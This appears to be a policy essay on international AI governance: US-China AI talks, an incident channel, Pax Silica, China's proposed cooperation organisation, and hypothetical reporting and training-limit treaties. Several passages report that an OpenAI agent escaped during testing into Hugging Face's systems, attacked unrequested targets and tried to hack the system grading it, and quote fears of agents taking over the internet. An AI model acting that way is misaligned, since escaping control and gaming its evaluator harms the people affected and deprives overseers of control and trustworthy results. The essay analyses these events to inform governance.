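American officials have still asked other governments to sign a declaration on AI supply chains. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026, and by June the coalition had 24 signatories.

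The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding. Its signatories intend to invest together, rely less on any single supplier and keep sensitive technology away from countries they distrust. The text does not name China, the supplier that most of them rely on too heavily.

This is arguably structural leadership. The United States proposed the terms, and other governments had a practical reason to accept them because American companies sell the chips and services those governments want. The United Arab Emirates is an example of how such an offer can work. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company that had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. A year later the Emirati government promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones as part of a deal for a very large data centre.

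Members of Pax Silica also have things the United States needs. South Korean companies make most of the world's advanced memory chips, Japanese companies supply materials that few others can make, and the Gulf states have energy and money. For them, signing looks more like a bargain than following a leader. The United States could not easily punish South Korea by cutting it out of the supply chain without hurting Nvidia.

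Signatories to Pax Silica take on no duty to make AI safer, and one of its main purposes is to outcompete China. It is probably best understood as structural leadership of a coalition that exists to compete. It could become relevant to common rules if its members made safety tests a condition for buying chips from one another, similar to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, but they have not proposed this.

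### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Three days after the White House published its AI plan in July 2025, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. The Chinese government suggested basing it in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn, though AI Safety in China, a newsletter, noted that the organization's timeline, leadership and structure were still unclear.

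China already had some experience of gathering support at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each passed without a vote and had more than 120 sponsors, including the other power. Both governments could evidently win agreement on general principles when they wanted to. Unlike a resolution, however, an organisation can hire staff and distribute computing power.

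On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at that summer's Shanghai conference. A founding agreement normally binds governments only after they have approved it at home, and it enters into force once enough of them have approved it. The 29 signatures therefore show how many governments were interested, not how many have accepted duties.

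When he made the proposal, Li said China would share its experience and products, particularly with developing countries. Chinese officials gave the organisation three purposes: to cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate AI governance. The first two offer members benefits, but only the third could lead to restrictions, and in 2025 China proposed no specific rule for it.

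China used the prospect of sharing something many governments want to bring them into a permanent body, which none of the AI summit hosts managed. This can be read as structural leadership through incentives, like the ozone fund agreed in London in 1990. An organisation with its own staff could also give later brokers some of the time and standing they have lacked at the UN.

But the London fund paid developing countries for the extra costs of obeying a rule. A government that joins China's organisation to get training or cheap computing power does not have to give anything up, so the benefits do not lead to restraint. They may still bring China goodwill, customers for its models and votes for its technical standards. Chinese commentators treated the Shanghai partnerships as a success in the race with the United States. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators thought that the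 Trump administration wanted to talk about AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage, particularly after the 28 countries had signed up.

The organisation is hard to call a bargain between equals, because China is so much larger than most of the other signatories. The smaller signatories' best protection is that they can also deal with the United States. For now, the organisation shows more Chinese leadership in creating an institution than in creating rules. If a signatory changed its law or its position at the UN to match something the organisation had agreed, that would be evidence of leadership in creating rules.

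### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China have also held direct talks on AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) traces these talks to November 2023, when the two governments recognised the need for them. Their delegations met in Geneva six months later, with modest results. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

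The talks then stopped. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a former American official recalled urging Trump's incoming team to continue them but finding it uninterested. According to the report, this changed in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability led the company to restrict access to it. Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals, who quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* also calls Mythos the biggest change, and adds that Chinese officials had recently set up a working group on technical standards for AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

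In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May (gov.cn). The White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which suggests two powers that manage their rivalry as peers. The full title of a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, adds that the two countries do not define the term the same way.

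The leaders also created a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs on goods that neither side considers sensitive. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that this left chips, AI and export controls "outside the room". This matters for structural leadership because, if chips are not up for negotiation, American negotiators cannot offer them in exchange for a promise about AI, and Chinese negotiators cannot ask for them.

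The United States and China held their first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Before the talks, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the American side. The two teams met alongside their trade consultations, and Bessent focused on creating the emergency channel.

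Both governments published the outcome on 26 September, Beijing time. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an American fact sheet with the same two commitments.

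The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. The Chinese list calls it AI throughout, so any Chinese agreement to the new name appears only in the American text. Since Trump could not get even a change of vocabulary into China's official text, he is unlikely to have dictated the rest.

*Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (Guangming Online, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, as saying that the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. This is broader than either list, since both mention only talking about risks and reporting incidents.

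### What the incident channel would have to do

A hotline is easier to agree on than a limit on AI because it costs little and neither government gains by ignoring a call. But each may have reasons to keep quiet about its own accidents. If an American company lost control of an agent that then broke into Chinese computers, a warning from the US government would help Chinese engineers protect their systems and make Chinese generals less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. It would also reveal what the agent can do and how badly its developer guarded it.

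So a warning is most attractive when the damage has already spread or looks deliberate, and least attractive when the other side has noticed nothing. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by AI Safety in China worried about this kind of misreading. She recommended that the two countries communicate about incidents, one of several narrow subjects on which their interests overlap, and called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic.

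A useful agreement would settle in advance when a government must give a warning. Governments adopted a convention on early notification five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. It requires a state to tell affected countries at once about an accident that may spread dangerous radiation across borders, and it lists the facts to include, such as the time and place. The AI channel has no comparable public terms. Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to require a warning, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

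One incident could already have tested it. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into systems run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both companies are based in the United States, and the American and Chinese governments might disagree about whether such an escape concerns China at all.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Bessent, for example, has Trump's confidence and knows his Chinese counterparts from the trade talks, which helps in reaching an agreement, but his department does not test AI models.

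Specialists also disagree about the purpose of the dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts two proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a mechanism for managing crises. Brookings objected that McGuire's approach would turn the talks into an arms control negotiation. McGuire's proposal would come closest to structural leadership, because the stronger side would be asking the weaker one for the larger concession. The United States would also have to offer or threaten something, because Beijing has no obvious reason to accept unequal limits otherwise.

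### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that the two countries would use the new dialogue to share testing methods and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A longer version of the report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that he hoped to exchange ideas on keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

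On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. This closed an important gap, because a company that cannot import a chip may still be able to use one abroad over the internet.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne reports that he said both that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes and that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. The first statement would cover an air defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself, as some ships' guns have done for decades, but the second probably would not. He defined neither "major" nor "involved", so a commander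 who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute might satisfy both statements.

The official Chinese account, published by the news agency Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi called for more communication and coordination on the security risks of AI, and said that AI must always remain under human control. He had used almost the same words in Washington in September.

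| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next meeting by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in major military operations | AI always under human control; nothing on the military |
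| Guardrails (November) | "At least minimum guardrails", according to Trump | Not mentioned |
| Wider cooperation (November) | Exchange of testing methods, expected by Bessent | More communication on security risks |

When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreed sentence in their own accounts, so each could later hold the other to it. The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement on military operations is only an American minister's description and a general Chinese principle consistent with it. Udinmwen (2026) reported a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but until it publishes the wording, it could deny having accepted any duty beyond Xi's principle.

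The "minimum guardrails" are even less solid. They come from an interview Trump gave to the American broadcaster NBC, as relayed by BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance collects news from other outlets and converts dollar figures into yen, so the quotations may have been translated. Even if they are accurate, Trump was describing a shared opinion, which does not support the headline's claim that the leaders agreed to guardrails.

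BigGo Finance reports that on the same day he opposed strong regulation to control and suppress superintelligence, and said he would not allow it. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, by contrast, he asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", which sounds more like a request to do business than a proposal to restrain AI.

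### Who changed position

People on each side have attributed the talks to their own country's strength. In May, Bessent told CNBC that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China about AI because the Americans were in the lead, according to the news-summary site ClawdBytes (2026). Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said the Americans came because they were afraid of losing that lead.

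Bessent's claim is the strongest argument that the agreements rest on American power. Beijing was alarmed by an American model that no Chinese company had matched, and a government that is behind has more reason to want warnings. Bessent also did much of the work on the channel himself. Tsinghua CISS complained that China had not set a clear agenda of its own, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

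The record of which government changed its position does not support him. China took part in the 2024 talks, and AI Safety in China suggested that Xi's remarks to Trump in late 2025 might show interest in resuming them. The Americans let the talks lapse and then returned to them. Washington changed its position most clearly, after a new model frightened people there. American technology affected both governments, but no official used it as a threat or an offer in the AI talks. Bessent's work on the channel looks more like brokerage by a minister of one of the parties.

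The September agreement is easier to describe as a bargain between equals. Each government accepted the same two commitments, in nearly the same words, and neither appears to have conceded anything to win the other's consent. The equality is in their duties, since the Americans have about five times the computing power. The agreed dialogue and telephone line leave both countries free to build whatever they like, so finding terms that suited them took little skill or pressure.

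Wu reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in Washington but considered the working groups important. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought regular contact between officials and militaries could make relations less dependent on the two leaders. The militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If officials use the AI channel often enough to learn what the other side considers serious, they may be able to write the thresholds the leaders left out.

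A sceptic would say that the two countries are still competing, only more politely. Trump had told reporters earlier in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value competing so much that aggressive joint action is very difficult. In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and argued that the best defence against them was for American companies to keep their lead.

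The chip restrictions of 16 November are the sceptic's best evidence. They were probably meant to compete with China rather than to put pressure on Xi before the meeting. If they had been meant as pressure, American officials would probably have offered to relax them in return for something. Bessent instead treated the two subjects as separate, saying that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. The military statement, if China confirms it, was probably a small bargain made despite the restrictions.

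It is also unclear whether other countries will adopt anything the two agree on. A phrase from the Obama–Xi climate announcement of 2014 reached the Paris Agreement within thirteen months. The UN's AI Dialogue could similarly take up the idea of reporting incidents, but it would need a new mandate to take up the Shenzhen statement, because the resolution that created the Dialogue excludes military AI.

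Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The announced agenda is tariffs, including cuts on about $30 billion of imports on each side and a trade truce that expires in January. On AI, the meeting would give China a chance to include Bessent's sentence about military operations in a text of its own, or to omit it again.

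## What leadership an AI agreement would need

Trump and Xi have agreed on a channel for AI incidents but have not said publicly when either government must use it. A treaty could specify that, and a far more ambitious one could limit how powerful a model anyone may train. Two hypothetical agreements, one of each kind, show how much a leader's work depends on what the parties are trying to agree on.

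### A duty to report serious incidents

Under the reporting agreement, a developer has 24 hours to tell its own government if one of its models breaks into other people's computers, copies itself beyond the developer's control or gives real help to someone planning a mass attack. The same deadline applies if a frontier model is stolen. If the harm could reach another country, the government has two more days to warn the other parties.

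Governments would first have to believe that such accidents cross borders and that a warning helps the receiver more than it harms the sender. This became easier to believe after OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Amodei added that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

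Each government would give up some secrecy in return for the other's warnings. Both would probably also want a promise that whoever receives a warning will not exploit the weakness it reveals.

Inspectors cannot look for a warning that a government never sent, so whether governments report accidents depends on how likely a hidden one is to be discovered. Suppose that a government loses 2 units through embarrassment and lost secrets if it reports an accident, and 10 units through lost trust if it hides one and other governments find out. Its expected loss from hiding is then 10 times the chance of discovery, so it does better to report whenever that chance is above 20%.

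Victims who trace an attack and whistleblowers both make discovery more likely. Outside evaluators could also help. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of evaluators much the same access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Without such people, governments could easily hide near misses, which nobody outside the company would notice.

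The agreement could begin with the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. It would work better as other countries joined, since people can run downloaded models anywhere, but members would still benefit if a state stayed out. It would need little money or pressure, apart from help for poorer countries to act on the warnings they receive.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which incidents count. Nuclear regulators rate accidents on a seven-level scale that two international agencies introduced in 1990. AI researchers could provide intellectual leadership by devising a similar scale. It would let negotiators argue about which level requires a warning, much as the common unit of ozone damage let ozone negotiators argue about totals. A broker could then draft the deadlines, the exemptions and the promise about misuse.

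### A verified limit on training

The second agreement forbids anyone to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model unless a joint body has accepted the developer's evidence that the model will be safe. Owners must register every site with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and inspectors may visit these sites.

At first, a secret project to break the limit would need so many chips that it would require a very large building and a large power supply. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips take about 290 days to reach the limit and 10,000 take nearly eight years. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after two years a developer could get the same ability from a ninth of the operations, and 10,000 chips could do the work in under eleven months. The parties would then have to keep lowering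 the limit and inspecting smaller sites.

The joint body's decisions would cause more disputes than the counting would. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project considers contested judgements about risk almost impossible to avoid, given the current state of the science. The project, a forecasting group, prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which inspectors could at least measure without having to agree on what is safe.

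Many of the tools for checking how a country uses its AI chips do not exist yet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) described six methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. They expected the methods to back one another up eventually, but warned that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

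Speed of detection matters as much as accuracy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A limit would reassure neither government if inspectors took a year to notice a breach, because in that time China could overtake the United States or the United States could double its lead.

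The United States and China would also both have to believe that unrestricted training is more dangerous than giving up the chance to win. China would be accepting a limit while it had about a fifth of America's computing power, so it would probably ask for chips. The United States would probably want inspections first. In 1946, American and Soviet delegates had much the same argument about the order of steps. Counting chips would reveal much less than examining models, so China might accept a cap on computing power even if it refused outside tests of its models.

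The limit would also need the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and those with very large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but China would not accept Taiwan's government as a party to a treaty. Some tuna-fishing organisations avoid this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "fishing entity", and a broker might find a similar formula for chips.

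Members could refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, as parties to the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs, and offer computing time to those that joined. Nobody could put comparable pressure on the United States or China. If either cheated, the other could punish it mainly by resuming its own AI training.

| Task | Reporting agreement | Training limit | Leadership it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
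| Shared belief | Accidents cross borders and warnings help | Unlimited training is riskier than losing a lead | Intellectual |
| Trade | Some secrecy for the other side's warnings | Freedom to train for safety, and perhaps inspections for chips | Entrepreneurial |
| Membership | The United States and China, then others | Both, plus chip suppliers and data-centre hosts | Structural, mainly for the limit |
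| Checking | Victims, whistleblowers, evaluators | Chip registers, monitoring devices, inspectors | Intellectual to design, entrepreneurial to agree on access |
| Payment or pressure | Help for poorer members | Chips for members, none for outsiders | Structural |

A broker could start work on the reporting agreement now, because both powers have already accepted the idea behind it. A training limit has to wait until both governments fear the technology more than they fear each other. Scientists or a serious accident might bring about that change, but a broker can do little about it.

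### Who should agree first

Lifland would start with the United States and China. He thinks learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot get enough time by slowing down alone. He wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

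One agreement he suggests is a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for this did not exist.

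Amodei puts the steps in a different order, though he says they need not happen strictly in turn. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, then democracies would coordinate with each other, and then democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wants to keep the export controls on chips while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. Keeping the controls would leave American negotiators with less to offer.

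Much of this disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. But even a year or two is longer than the lead over China that Amodei describes. To gain that time, the United States would have to persuade China to slow down or widen its own lead, so Amodei's position is closer to Lifland's than it first appears.

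Others would begin with middle powers, countries that have some influence but cannot match the United States or China. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that they should act together, and said that on AI they should not be forced to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). GIGA (2025), a German research institute, urged the EU to work with emerging AI economies to align their rules and influence global standards. Such a coalition could act without waiting for Washington or Beijing. It could require any company that sells AI in its markets to report incidents, which would cover many American and Chinese developers.

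Middle powers would have much more trouble imposing a training limit. Even the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which have some leverage over American chip companies, depend on them. Chatham House reports that middle powers have become less willing to pursue strict rules because they worry about access to frontier technology, and that few countries outside Europe have copied the EU's AI law.

António Guterres and his supporters prefer the UN, where countries without advanced AI have a say in rules that will affect them. Chatham House worries that the UN's reliance on consensus produces weak texts, and that spending cuts have left it even shorter of technical capacity. The UN would therefore be better at bringing more countries into a reporting agreement that already works than at designing a limit on AI training.

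A fourth group doubts that the world needs one regime. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a study of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO and the African Union. The bodies differed on methods but agreed on much of what AI governance should achieve. On transparency, for example, Asian and Pacific economies rely on officials to authorise the use of AI in decisions, Southeast Asian countries tell the people affected, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turbov argues that governments could accept one another's rules if they give equivalent protection, and could continue in another forum if a dispute blocked one.

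This would work reasonably well for reporting, since different national laws could all produce the same warning, but badly for a training limit, because a developer could move to the country with the loosest limit. Turbov's evidence is also limited because it consists of what organisations have written, and governments at AI summits have agreed on wording easily.

The Trump administration opposes any global regime because it wants each country to remain free to set its own rules. CEPA's president, Alina Polyakova, objects to regulation from above because she thinks legislators cannot foresee what AI will do, so their laws are out of date almost as soon as they pass. She thinks AI may come to be governed by rules that developers build into their models. Developers could introduce such rules quickly, but one could drop its rules to gain customers, which would put pressure on the others to follow.

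Chatham House suspects that a durable system may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. If so, people who write drafts now could still have an effect, because governments in a hurry tend to use what is available.

### Companies that know more than their regulators

In the ozone talks, DuPont knew more than any government about substitutes for CFCs, but government scientists could measure the ozone layer themselves. AI developers own much of the evidence about the danger as well. Chatham House compares estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on equipment in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to carry out and enforce its AI law. Regulators can do little testing of their own on such budgets.

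Some of the relevant knowledge therefore reaches governments through employees. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing such research. The signatories, who know how the work is done, were asking for the kind of verification that a training limit would need.

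AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a correct line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The law of the sea convention took nearly three times as long just to enter into force.

Negotiators have a partial remedy for this. The members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a vote that binds all of them, without each country ratifying the change. An AI treaty could similarly set the procedure and let a technical committee choose the number of operations. Governments would then have to trust the committee, and a government that expected to lose votes there might refuse to join.

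### Whether a company can lead

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable.

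This is an attempt at leadership by example. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top." For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

The delay itself probably gained very little time. In the AI Futures Project's model, it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so much of the time is not lost. The waiting period could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI increasingly took over AI research. The group expects it would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work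 by about four weeks. A period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All these estimates are very uncertain.

Critics found the offer inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50, but revised this to 85 after seeing the details. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages others to race. Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place too, though he thinks the effect is weaker.

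A delay of two or three days could still matter if it persuaded others to do more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, competitors have some reason to take it seriously. It is too soon to judge whether they will follow.

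Amodei's September essay has had more time to influence others. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed it, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary accord six companies signed with Trump later that month covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei notes that the accord recommends something similar to his embedded evaluators. But the Hugging Face incident had alarmed the whole industry before he wrote the essay, and it explains the accord at least as well as the essay does.

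Companies also face limits that governments do not. Rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. His method of spreading good practice depends on recruits, customers and journalists, but most Chinese developers compete for different ones. Anthropic also has a stake in its own advice, since the export controls it supports hold back its Chinese competitors.

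A company can help most by showing that an inspection method works. If evaluators spend a year inside Anthropic without leaking its secrets, a negotiator can cite their experience when another government claims that inspection is impossible. This would help with both hypothetical agreements, but it would not enable Anthropic to make a foreign government accept them.

### Who could broker an agreement

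A broker between the United States and China would need access to both, a reputation for fairness, people who understand the technology, and enough time in the role to learn what each side will accept.

| Candidate | Access to both powers | Neutrality | Expertise | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Good | High | Strong universities | Short, unless it keeps its team after the summit |
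| Singapore | Good | Doubtful since Pax Silica | Strong in government | Long |
| UN Secretary-General | Good in Beijing, poor in Washington | High | Can draw on the scientific panel | At least five years |
| Co-chairs of the UN Dialogue | Mostly through diplomats in New York | Mixed | Few staff of their own | One session |

Switzerland is due to host the AI summit in 2027. American and Chinese officials have already met in Geneva, to discuss AI in May 2024 and tariffs a year later. Switzerland belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, and its two federal institutes of technology have built their own language model. But it is a small exporter that the United States can easily hurt, as Trump showed in 2025 with a 39% tariff.

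The summit would give Swiss diplomats about a year in the role. Velasco and colleagues suggested choosing each host two years ahead, which would give hosts longer to prepare. They also proposed separate talks for the countries and companies with the most advanced AI, leaving the host free to run a broader programme for everyone else. Swiss officials could use the smaller talks to draft a severity scale for incidents, and the larger meeting to explain it to other governments.

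Singapore has more experience with AI policy. GIGA describes Singapore's voluntary framework for AI governance as a model for other countries in Southeast Asia. In 2025, Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research, and in 2027 it will chair ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Turbov thinks ASEAN has more influence than its technology would suggest because it works with both Washington and Beijing without adopting either's programme.

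Singapore's neutrality is less secure. It has signed Pax Silica, which Chinese officials have reason to regard as hostile, while GIGA reports that Chinese start-ups like to move there to avoid American trade restrictions. China and the United States therefore each have a reason to suspect it of helping the other. But both also find it useful, so it can still act as a broker. Tommy Koh's seabed negotiations required everyone to trust him to describe their positions accurately, but not to regard Singapore as disinterested.

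The next UN Secretary-General will have more time than any summit host, but the Trump administration has rejected the UN as a place to make rules on AI. The Dialogue's new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have less time and also have a problem with access to Beijing, because South Korea is an American ally and Saint Kitts and Nevis has long recognised Taiwan instead. UN officials would be more useful after the United States and China had agreed on something, when other governments would want to join without seeming to accept terms dictated by them.

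For now, Scott Bessent and his Chinese counterparts negotiate directly, as Moravcsik would expect. They could probably finish a reporting agreement by themselves. An outsider would be more useful once many countries had to sign the same text. In September the two governments could each publish a version with its own name for the technology. A treaty needs a single name, and both governments would more easily accept one from a Swiss or Singaporean draft.
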